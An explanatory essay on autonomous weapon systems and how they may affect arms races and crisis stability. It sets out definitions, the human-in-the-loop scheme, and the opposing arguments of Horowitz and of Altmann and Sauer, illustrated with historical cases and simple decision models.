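# Autonomous weapons, arms races and crisis stability

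## What autonomous weapons, arms races and crisis stability are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used limited kinds for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Several states are now developing kinds that could search a wide area and attack vehicles, ships, aircraft or people. Autonomous weapons overlap with uncrewed systems, which are vehicles with no people on board. But a pilot on the ground may steer an uncrewed aircraft and fire every shot, and a gun on a crewed warship may select and attack targets by itself.

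The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. In July 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics published an open letter calling for a ban and likening the weapons' potential to that of gunpowder and nuclear arms. Most of the early debate concerned law and ethics, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for its mistakes. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argued that scholars had paid too little attention to how the weapons would affect peace between states. One question is whether rivals who build them will push each other into an arms race. Another is whether a crisis becomes harder to keep from turning into a war if machines fight faster than people can follow.

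### The Pentagon's definition

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Much of the literature starts from the US Department of Defense's definition. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies the term to any weapon that, "once activated", can choose its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

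The words "once activated" mean that a person still decides whether to switch the weapon on or launch it, but the weapon then selects the particular target, such as a tank or radar. The directive contrasts such weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Because the distinction depends on who picks the target, a crude device can count as autonomous even though a very advanced missile may not.

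The distinction becomes unclear where it depends on the phrase "specific target group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that an operator selected those tanks.

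The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most proposals for autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. People often misread it as a ban, but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Nor does it require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy. The think tank CSIS made these points before the 2023 revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The definitions here come from the 2023 text.

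### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe autonomy by the operator's place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, uses the common three-part scheme from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and orders the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects the target and attacks, but a supervisor watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon does this without supervision. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers the second and third categories, and its semi-autonomous category roughly matches the first.

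The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that is a US Navy ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles, shows why a military might move a person from "in" the loop to "on" it. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about seven seconds, so a crew member who has to approve each burst may do so too late. The crew can therefore set the gun to detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically, while keeping the power to stop it. The Pentagon exempts such supervised defences from its senior review if they fire at objects rather than people and protect a crewed ship or base against attacks that leave little time to respond.

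Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are small flying weapons that circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks the source without an operator choosing the particular radar. That arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive, which kept a human in the loop. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, though that account comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

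A drone swarm can be at any of the three points. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 Perdix micro-drones that made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. A swarm that flies autonomously need not attack autonomously. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, and it has marketed them with an "operator on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. According to Just Security, a military can use design and standing orders to run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

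Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and the degree can change during a single mission. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, dislikes the loop scheme for this reason. According to Leys, the board sees autonomy as a division of mental work between person and computer that may differ for navigation, target recognition and the decision to fire. The loop terms remain in use because they focus attention on the decision to attack, which matters most for the risk of war.

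Whether autonomous weapons are new also depends on the definition. Altmann and Sauer call guns like the Phalanx "automatic" because they repeat programmed actions within tight limits, in a fairly simple environment, against inanimate targets. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, and wrote in 2017 that no such weapon was yet operational. Under the Pentagon's definition, autonomous weapons had already been in service for decades, including the Phalanx in its automatic mode and the Harpy. Altmann and Sauer concede that there is a large grey area between the two classes. The disagreement matters for later arguments because people who count the Phalanx as autonomous can point to a long record without catastrophe, while others will reply that the record concerns a different kind of machine.

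### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their forces at abnormal rates in response to each other. Armies regularly replace worn-out equipment and take up new technology, and they would do much of this even if they had no particular enemy. This modernisation becomes a race only when its pace rises well above the usual (researchers have proposed numerical thresholds) and each side is buying in response to the other.

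The second condition is hard to check for autonomous weapons because much of the technology comes from civilian industry. Cheap sensors for self-driving cars, for example, are useful to every army. Two rivals may field similar drones in the same year because the same parts came on the market, without either reacting to the other. Altmann and Sauer expect a race, but they describe the military side of the development as "evolutionary", an acceleration of an old trend of replacing labour with machines.

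Arms purchases often turn into a race because of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by Robert Jervis, is the best-known treatment of the idea. A state that fears attack buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are for defence, so it buys some too, and the first state has spent money without becoming any safer. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when the weapons a state would buy for defence look the same as those it would buy for attack. If defence is easier and defensive weapons look different, a state can protect itself without frightening others.

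A security dilemma is a situation, whereas an arms race is something states do. States can face the dilemma for years without racing, because they lack the money or find ways to reassure each other. A race can also occur without a dilemma, when one side intends to conquer and the other knows it.

Autonomy complicates Jervis's second point. Whether a drone needs an operator's approval to fire may depend on a software setting, and Altmann and Sauer observe that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside. A rival that can't tell which it faces may well assume the worst. Even use in battle may not reveal whether a weapon is autonomous. A United Nations report in 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer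 disputes this.

### Deterrence and the fear of surprise attack

States arm partly to deter attacks, by making a potential attacker expect failure or unacceptable punishment. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished these two forms of deterrence around 1960. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail, for example by placing mines, air defences and troops along a border. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gains even if the attack succeeded, as with nuclear retaliation. Autonomous weapons could serve either purpose. A state with a large stock of drones could use them for denial by threatening to sink landing craft, or for punishment by threatening the enemy's power stations.

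In either case, the forces behind the threat must be able to survive the enemy's first strike. If a surprise attack can destroy them on the ground, the attacker need not fear failure or retaliation. A less obvious requirement is that a government must expect to be better off if it holds back. If it expects to be attacked whatever it does, it has little reason to wait.

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed where this leads in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), calling it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to kill, and each would be content to see the other leave. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. The burglar knows this and so has a reason to shoot, which the householder also knows. Either may therefore shoot out of fear that the other is frightened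 enough to shoot first.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. Suspicion gives two armed people a reason to fire only if shooting first is better than shooting second. If both were behind bulletproof glass, they might still suspect each other, but neither would have a reason to fire. The strength of the temptation depends on what each side would lose by waiting, which one can try to calculate. Intentions matter too, but crisis stability concerns the incentives the weapons themselves create when intentions are in doubt.

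Writers on nuclear weapons also use a broader term, strategic stability, for the condition in which states see no need to start or escalate a war that neither side wants. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stresses that strategic stability does not rule out war. A government may still choose to fight because it believes its core interests are at stake. Strategic stability protects only against wars that come from pressure to act before the other side does.

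### Two kinds of stability

Altmann and Sauer draw from the Cold War the lesson that instability has two dimensions, which they define using a 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress. Deploying a new weapon undermines arms-race stability if it is likely to provoke a counter-deployment, which then provokes a further one. Crisis stability concerns forces that already exist. A weapon undermines it by adding a strong incentive to attack during a crisis, above all to attack quickly, before leaders have had time to gather reliable information and think.

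Missiles with multiple warheads show the difference. From 1970 the United States, and a few years later the Soviet Union, deployed ballistic missiles that carried several nuclear warheads, each with its own target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys about 50 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50, so attacking first is foolish. With ten warheads per missile, 20 missiles can cover all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 80 in reserve. Neither side has built more missiles, but each now has a reason to fire first and to fear that the other will.

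A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The arms race continued in warheads, which a count of launchers would have missed. As the number of warheads grew, so did the fear of a first strike and the pressure to launch on warning, which meant firing in the ten to thirty minutes before the enemy's warheads arrived. The two governments later singled out multiple-warhead missiles for reduction.

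Submarines are the opposite case. Fear for the safety of land-based forces encouraged both sides to put missiles at sea, which Altmann and Sauer cite as an example of crisis instability feeding the arms race. But a submarine that the enemy cannot find is a poor target for a first strike, and its owner can afford to wait. The submarines added to the build-up and made a crisis safer. (Forces that can survive an attack and retaliate give a state what strategists call a second-strike capability.)

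Evidence about arms race stability is therefore not enough to judge crisis stability, or the reverse. States might adopt autonomous weapons slowly, without a race, and the weapons could still make a confrontation more dangerous. States might also race to build defences that leave an attacker with nothing to gain.

### Speed and human control

The dispute over autonomous weapons is mainly about two of their features, one of which is speed. A remotely piloted aircraft has to send data to its operator and wait for a command. A weapon that needs no command avoids this delay and can fight at machine speed, which means it senses, decides and fires faster than people can follow or approve step by step. Leys describes a feedback loop in which faster weapons leave people less time to react, which gives armed forces a reason to automate more, which makes combat faster again.

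The other feature is reduced human control. After activation, the weapon's behaviour depends on software that people wrote or trained beforehand, without knowing exactly what situation it would meet. Leys thinks better testing can help only to a limited extent, because a more adaptable weapon could easily defeat a perfectly predictable one, and because each side keeps replacing its systems with new ones whose interactions nobody has observed.

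The two features often occur together, but a weapon can have one without the other. The Phalanx is extremely fast, but a crew supervises it. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, may lie still for a long time until it detects the sound of an enemy vessel, and then it fires without anyone's approval. A weapon's speed is also different from decision time, which is the time leaders or commanders have to judge a situation before they must act. A gun can fire within a second in a crisis that gives a president a week to decide. One of the main disputes is how much fast weapons shorten the time for political decisions.

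There are three main positions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, holds that fielding autonomous weapons does not by itself produce a hostile arms race. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, Frank Sauer, a political scientist, and others hold that the weapons will spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. A third group holds that autonomy can strengthen deterrence, because it can make a defender's forces harder to disable and an attack on them less likely to succeed.

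## Horowitz's case that fielding autonomous weapons need not start a hostile race

Michael Horowitz set out his position in *When Speed Kills*, an article published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in September 2019. He wrote it before he held his Pentagon post, which Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) dates to 2022–2024. He asks how two features of autonomous weapons, their speed and the loss of human control, might each affect arms races, deterrence and crises. He draws on classic research in security studies and on military history, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk of the same title.

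Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reports that Horowitz thought progress towards autonomous weapons unlikely to disturb peacetime relations between states in the short term, but was less sure about the long term. Horowitz thought an arms race could start if states feared each other's progress enough to override their own doubts about the weapons.

### Buying without racing

Horowitz separates the development and deployment of autonomous weapons from their effect on arms races. States can want the weapons for reasons that have little to do with what a rival is buying. According to Sullivan's *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz told a seminar of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, that speed, precision, bandwidth and decision-making draw the leaders of nuclear-capable countries to military AI. An army that often misses its targets, for example, has a use for precision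 whatever its rivals are buying.

GovAI's summary mentions research and development by major powers, middle powers and non-state actors. Many of them have no quarrel with one another, which fits this view. Horowitz made a similar point about military AI in general in a report with Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2021) compares the spread of AI through armed forces to the earlier spread of computers and networks, and finds that it looks more like "routine adoption of new technologies" than a fervent race.

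In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz also said that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. If fielding such weapons were enough to start a race, one would expect ship defence guns to have started several by now. But the count includes many weapons that Altmann and Sauer would call merely automatic, so it is much weaker evidence about drones that search a province for vehicles to destroy.

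### The part played by politics

Horowitz bases his view of technology on what he thinks causes wars. He writes that "countries go to war for political reasons" and that accidental wars have been "more myth than reality", in a passage of the article that Roberts (2021) quotes in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*. He expects AI to have a fairly modest effect on wars between states unless it reaches "truly science fiction levels".

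That passage's reasoning about war also applies to arms races. In the years after 1906, Britain and Germany raced to build dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship. The United States and Japan built them too, but Britain measured its fleet against Germany's, and a British yard built the battlecruiser Kongō for Japan, then an ally. The countries were all buying much the same weapon, and their political relations determined which of them saw each other's purchases as a threat. On this view, autonomous drones would give states that are already hostile another thing to compete in, but would not create hostility between states that had no dispute.

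Sechser, Narang and Talmadge, who edited the special issue in which the article appeared, make a similar argument in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability*, the book that reprints it. They argue that geography, strategy, domestic politics and the distribution of power all shape how a new technology affects relations between states, and that people tend to overrate new weapons. Many expected poison gas to transform warfare after its first use in the First World War, but it soon proved less practical than ordinary explosives and easier to counter. Talmadge's article in the issue covers the Cold War, when, in Grauer's summary of it, new technologies rarely created a reason to escalate on their own and more often sped up pressures that came from political and military choices.

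Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a compatible result with a mathematical model. Two states are developing a technology that is useful to its owner but dangerous to both, for example because it could escalate a crisis by mistake. Each must decide whether to deploy it before learning how to make it safer. If the two are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the trailing state is capable enough, it may deploy early. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference comes from the rivalry and the trailing state's capability. The model can't show that real governments behave this way, but it does show that the political argument is coherent, though not reassuring about intense rivalries.

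### Could evidence refute "not by itself"?

An obvious objection to Horowitz's argument is that it gives governments very little help in predicting whether fielding autonomous weapons will lead to an arms race. Hardly anything causes an arms race by itself. If no race follows, Horowitz is right, and if one does, he can say that politics caused it.

The best reply is to turn the claim into a comparison. If politics is the main cause of arms races, states on good terms should be able to field autonomous weapons without responding to each other's purchases. Among hostile states, a rival's autonomous weapons should raise spending no more than other new weapons of similar military value. Evidence could disprove either prediction. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which could serve for this test because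 it is stated in terms of military spending.

This test would be hard to run. Much of the relevant spending is on software, which budgets rarely list separately, and a drone may be autonomous or remotely controlled depending on a setting. So the claim could be refuted in principle, but a defender could maintain it for a long time despite fairly strong evidence against it.

The exception for "science fiction levels" is a bigger weakness. Horowitz gives no threshold in that passage, and people keep moving the line between science fiction and ordinary software, as he notes in his 2026 article on strategic stability. Scholars once thought that a computer able to beat people at chess would be "smart", but when one did, they called it programming. They then said the same about Go. The forecast needs a clearer threshold, such as a drone force that can run a campaign for a week without orders. Without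 one, critics and defenders of the forecast could disagree about whether AI had already crossed the line, and neither could prove the other wrong.

A deeper objection is that weapons can themselves worsen political relations. In a security dilemma, each side reads the other's purchases as a sign of hostile intent. Two states that were merely wary of each other may be enemies five years later, partly because of what they bought in between. The dreadnought race shows some of this too. Britain and Germany were rivals for political reasons, but the new ships had a good deal to do with how hard they raced, because they made older battleships obsolete, which wiped out much of Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up.

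Horowitz can accept most of this. His claim that the weapon is not a sufficient cause of a race is compatible with it being a contributing cause, and Talmadge's findings about the Cold War suggest that contributing causes are the usual kind. But if a weapon can speed up an existing rivalry, his reassurance is weakest for the states most likely to buy it in large numbers.

### What states cannot know

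Horowitz emphasizes uncertainty more than most writers on arms races do. Horowitz (2016) wrote of "vast uncertainty" about what AI would make possible for armed forces. He noted that simple autonomous weapons already existed, while robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick still seemed to be on the horizon. Grauer reports that the 2019 article extends the point to how the weapons will perform in use. The uncertainty also covers how far other states have progressed, which is hard to judge because so much AI research has both civilian and military uses.

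The other part concerns software. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and an analyst can make a decent guess at what the missile inside will do, but an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on its programming, which a rival cannot photograph. Even a captured drone may reveal little, since its owner can change the rules for opening fire in the next update. The owner's own engineers cannot always explain why a trained system classified one truck as a target and ignored another, so a commander may also be unsure what the weapon will do in an untested setting.

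Horowitz points out that this kind of ignorance makes agreements on limits harder to write. A government that cannot see its rival's progress may assume the worst and hurry, but if it also doubts its own weapons, it has a reason to wait. According to Grauer, Horowitz thinks a race could follow if fear of what others are doing outweighs officers' unease about systems they do not yet trust.

One can write this condition as a comparison of expected losses, although Horowitz does not. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon fielded now fails disastrously, and *M* the cost if it does. Let *q* be the chance of war with a rival that has such weapons, and *L* the extra loss from fighting that war without them. A government that cares only about these four things fields the weapon early if

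*q* × *L* > *p* × *M*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *M* is 20 units of harm and *L* is 50. Fielding the weapon now then brings an expected loss of 2. A government that puts *q*, the chance of war, at 1% expects to lose 0.5 by waiting, so it waits. If it puts *q* at 10%, it expects to lose 5 by waiting, so it fields the same weapon. The political argument is in effect a claim about *q*, and the argument from military caution is that officers take *p* and *M* seriously.

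The comparison also shows why uncertainty does not reliably favour restraint. Officers can study their own weapon's failures on a test range, but must guess at a rival's progress from parades, leaks and intelligence reports. A frightened government may therefore estimate *p* fairly realistically but greatly overestimate *L*.

### Why armed forces might hold back

Horowitz thinks militaries have reasons to be cautious about new weapons, although popular accounts of military AI often assume that generals want every one as soon as possible. In his 2026 article he writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and that a system with serious safety flaws by definition does not work well. He adds that militaries want full control over their weapons. He makes both points mainly about nuclear forces, where a mistake would do the most harm, but they apply to some degree to any weapon that might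 fire on the wrong side.

Modern armed forces act on this caution by testing new systems strictly before using them. Horowitz reports that fear of being unable to validate AI fully is a key obstacle to its adoption in the US military. A weapon that learns from data is hard to certify because testers cannot try every situation it may face.

Armed forces have sometimes been too cautious about adopting new weapons. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles because their soldiers knew them, although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Horowitz cites research suggesting that the delay hurt the Union army's performance. He also cites a survey about close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. Soldiers on the ground preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities,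 which suggests that the people most exposed to a weapon's mistakes may not be eager to give it more autonomy.

The usual counterexample is cyber security. Armed forces run information systems that they know attackers can break into, so wanting systems that work has not stopped them from fielding flawed ones. Horowitz replies that a networked system may work well until someone hacks it, while an algorithm can also fail without any enemy action, because its training data were poor or someone used it for the wrong task. That distinction is fair for faults that show up in trials, but it helps less with faults that appear only when two rivals' weapons interact. As Leys observed, nobody can test those interactions in advance, so a weapon could pass every test and still behave badly in its first real confrontation.

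### Caution under pressure from a rival

A harder objection is that caution may give way just when it is most needed. Scharre made this argument in an essay on the think tank's site, CNAS (2019). He feared that belief in a race would lead everyone to "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", and did not think falling behind in AI was the main danger for a country. A government that believes it is in a race may rush even if it is wrong, and its haste then gives other governments a reason to believe in the race too.

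Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that officers may not want to take people out of the loop, but competition may push them to do it anyway. He cited Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on the problem of fighting an opponent whose machines decide faster. Even an officer who distrusts autonomous weapons can conclude that losing to them would be worse.

Officers may not have the final say. In a footnote to the 2026 article, Horowitz foresees conflict between armed forces reluctant to adopt unproven technology and states that want to adopt it faster because they expect wars at machine speed. In 2020, Grauer had already asked in which political settings the military's doubts about a weapon would prevail over civilian leaders' fear of an adversary. The answer may depend on the type of government. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, so they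 may welcome machines that a small group of loyalists can direct from a central command post. Such a ruler might accept a less reliable weapon to reduce the risk of a coup.

Caution also requires people to know that a weapon is unreliable. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also studies military AI, found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it and are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Horowitz expects this overconfidence to be strongest early in a technology's life, when people expect more of it than it can do. They may come to distrust it later, after accidents, even though it has improved by then. If he is right, armed forces could be least careful with the earliest and worst versions of the weapon.

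The best defence of Horowitz here is that even a frightened state gains nothing from weapons that fail. If it expects to fight soon, it has strong reasons to want drones that keep working and hit the enemy rather than its own troops. Horowitz also expects a race to the bottom on safety only under particular conditions. If AI improves slowly, officers will judge it unready and not use it. If it improves very fast, the weapons may become reliable before many accidents happen. The risk is greatest in between, when the technology is good enough to excite people but still has serious faults.

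This reply is reasonable, but it proves less than it seems to. A fearful state only needs a weapon that works better than what it has now, so it may accept a drone that fails one time in five if the alternative is no drone. Under pressure, such a state gives up the extra year of trials that would have found the rarer faults, including those that could start or widen a war. Military caution therefore probably slows the spread of autonomous weapons between states that feel fairly safe, but between states that expect to fight each other, it is more likely to keep out useless weapons than dangerous ones.

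### The danger of losing faster

Horowitz is much less reassuring about crises than about arms races. At the Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar, according to Sullivan, he saw "some risk" in automating the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, but potentially a "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional military uses of autonomy. The reason, he writes in another passage that Roberts quotes from the 2019 article, is that a state able to fight at machine speed could lose faster as well as win faster.

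Imagine two navies facing each other across a strait during a dispute over an island. If it would take either side a week to cripple the other, a government that suspects an attack can wait a day for better information and still have most of its fleet. If swarms of drones could disable the other side's headquarters and missile boats within an hour, a day's wait might cost it the war. That sharpens Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, although neither government has become more aggressive. (Horowitz adds that the fear of rapid defeat could tempt nuclear-armed states to automate parts of their nuclear forces.)

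Horowitz argues that any fast weapon puts pressure on stability if it threatens an opponent's command and control, meaning the headquarters and communications through which the opponent directs its forces. Even a very fast missile launched by a human crew could do this. The point is fair, but it does little to reassure a state that faces both kinds of weapon. Autonomy also lets many weapons keep fighting at that pace after the first salvo without waiting for new orders, which a fast missile cannot do.

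Horowitz thinks uncertainty might deter an attacker. As Grauer explains, a state considering a first strike has to worry about whether its own autonomous weapons will work as intended, and it cannot know what rules the other side has programmed into the weapons that might respond. It may therefore decide that the attack is too risky.

This restraint is in tension with the argument from military caution. Horowitz expects armed forces to wait to field autonomous weapons until they can trust them. But doubt about one's own weapons helps discourage a surprise attack, and every successful test removes some of that doubt. By the time cautious officers are satisfied, their force will be better suited to striking first. They would still be uncertain about the enemy's programming, since a rival has every reason to keep it secret. That uncertainty can also encourage an attack, because a government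 that thinks the other side's drones might attack on their own has one more reason to destroy them early.

The danger in crises also bears on Horowitz's view of arms races. The faster a state could lose a war, the more it stands to lose by fighting one without comparable weapons, so *L* in the comparison above grows. With *L* at 50, a government had to put the chance of war above 4% before it fielded the half-tested weapon. If machine speed raises *L* to 200, a chance above 1% is enough. Which states think war is that likely still depends on politics, but the weapon's speed lowers the threshold, so more of them exceed it.

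## The case that autonomous weapons lead to arms races and unstable crises

Altmann and Sauer call autonomous weapons "prone to proliferation and bound to foment an arms race", and expect the race to leave states with forces that make a crisis more likely to turn into a war. Horowitz, by contrast, holds that hostile politics causes arms races and that a new weapon at most adds to them. Altmann and Sauer begin by arguing that it takes little to build such a weapon.

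### How easily the weapons could spread

Autonomous weapons have few of the bottlenecks that slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs ore, centrifuges and a large state effort, and other governments can try to stop it by blocking the sale of a few rare components. Many of the parts for autonomous weapons come from civilian industry, which keeps making them cheaper. Writing in 2017, Altmann and Sauer gave the example of lidar, the laser sensor that gives a self-driving car a view all around it, whose price had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The step from a remotely piloted drone to an autonomous one is mostly software, which is easy to copy and easy for hackers to steal. Altmann and Sauer thought engineers could already make an armed drone fire by itself whenever a simple algorithm recognised a pattern. The number of countries with armed drones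 had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and they thought any country developing such drones could also give them some autonomy.

The best-known version of this argument is in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed. The letter predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to mass-produce and certain to reach the black market. It offers little support for calling an arms race inevitable beyond the fact that the weapons need no rare materials. Its signatories included thousands of AI and robotics researchers, who could judge how soon the technology would work, but their expertise doesn't extend to how governments respond to each other's weapons.

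Leys rejected the comparison with the Kalashnikov. That rifle spread because it was simple, cheap, easy to master and almost unbreakable, while an autonomous weapon able to fight a modern military is complex and becoming more so. He expected only the most advanced armed forces to have effective ones in the near and medium term. Altmann and Sauer would accept part of this, since they distinguish sophisticated weapons from crude ones that could not face a strong opponent. A militia may soon be able to improvise a drone that dives at anything that moves, but a race between the United States and China would involve expensive, sophisticated weapons, which spread more slowly.

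A bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't explain why other states would want to follow. Altmann and Sauer write that if a leading state deployed the weapons, it would be "comparably easy – and thus very likely" that others would do the same, but ease alone doesn't give a state a motive. Many armies bought satellite navigation receivers as the price fell, mostly without trying to match a rival. Easy spread could even make racing less attractive, because a lead that others can soon copy is not worth much. In an interview with International Reports, a journal of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Sauer said that no country would have a monopoly on autonomy like the one the United States had for a while on stealth technology. Hansen and Sauer (2019), in *Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, concluded that American strategy on these weapons would not improve security in the medium or long term.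 A government might agree with all of this and still fear falling behind.

### The fear of being slower

That fear comes from the control link, the radio connection on which a remotely piloted weapon depends. An enemy can jam or hijack the link, or use it to find the weapon. The link also adds a delay. If two drones approach each other at a combined 500 metres per second and one waits two seconds for its operator, they are a kilometre closer before it can fire. The other drone, if it needs no operator, may already have fired. Altmann and Sauer consider this delay much more important than jamming and expect that "operational speed will reign supreme" in every domain. In a short early version of the article, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, they asked who would allow a "killer robot gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American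 politicians believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. It was actually behind, but the belief helped to speed up the American build-up.

The same fear can push two governments into a race that neither wants. Suppose each scores 4 if neither builds the weapons, 3 if it alone builds them, 2 if both do, and 1 if only its rival does. Let *r* be the chance that the rival builds. Holding back scores 4 − 3*r* on average and building scores 3 − *r*, so a government holds back as long as *r* is below one half. Now suppose machine speed makes it disastrous to be the only side without the weapons, and that outcome scores −5 instead of 1. Holding back now scores 4 − 9*r*, and the government builds once *r* exceeds one eighth. Easy spread does matter here, because if any competent rival could build the weapons and nobody can inspect its software, it is hard to be confident that *r* is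 that low.

Altmann and Sauer's main evidence that governments feel this pressure comes from Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) quotes his remarks at a Washington Post forum on March 30, 2016. Work said, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," except in things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide "how we can best compete".

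Like Horowitz, Work thought autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they would keep decisions among a handful of leaders, according to the Daily Herald. In a December 2015 speech, which Leys quotes, he said these regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", as he believed Soviet planners had done.

These remarks are good evidence that a senior official expected the pressure, but weaker evidence that governments would give in to it. Altmann and Sauer report that Work thought lethal authority would "inexorably" be delegated. At the forum, however, he spoke only of what a competitor might do, and said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" its answer. In the interview, Sauer paraphrased Work's position as refusing to be the first across the Rubicon but being ready to be the second. A government that prefers mutual restraint behaves the same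 way in the example above. The danger is that officials in Moscow or Beijing may take the same speech as a sign that Washington is getting ready, and raise their estimate of *r*.

Michael Carl Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, is more measured in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He thinks a gradual shift is more likely than a sudden one, with crewed, remotely piloted and autonomous systems existing side by side for decades. He still expects some instability, though he finds it difficult to say how much. He also quotes an enthusiast who believes one autonomous fighter could shoot down a whole fleet of crewed aircraft. If that were true, the new fighter would make existing air forces obsolete, much as the dreadnought did older battleships, and every advanced air force would have to respond.

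### From a race to a crisis

Altmann and Sauer next imagine two rivals whose swarms operate close to each other during a severe crisis. A missile fired by one swarm would reach the other in seconds, so the software must decide almost instantly whether it is under attack, and whether to evade or shoot back before it loses its weapons. Sunlight glinting off a surface might look like a rocket flame. That error, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a software bug could trigger a "counterattack" on a side that had not attacked, and the second swarm would then be responding to a real attack.

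During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems produced several false alarms. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and a training tape loaded into a warning computer caused another. Each time, people double-checked and held back, which they could do because even missiles took many minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

Testing cannot remove the danger, because each side can test only its own software. Suppose each side's software has 20 settings, each with two possible values. Each program then has about a million possible configurations, and the two together have about a trillion. Engineers could sample these combinations in a simulator, but they would not know which configuration the enemy had chosen, and the enemy could change it just before a battle.

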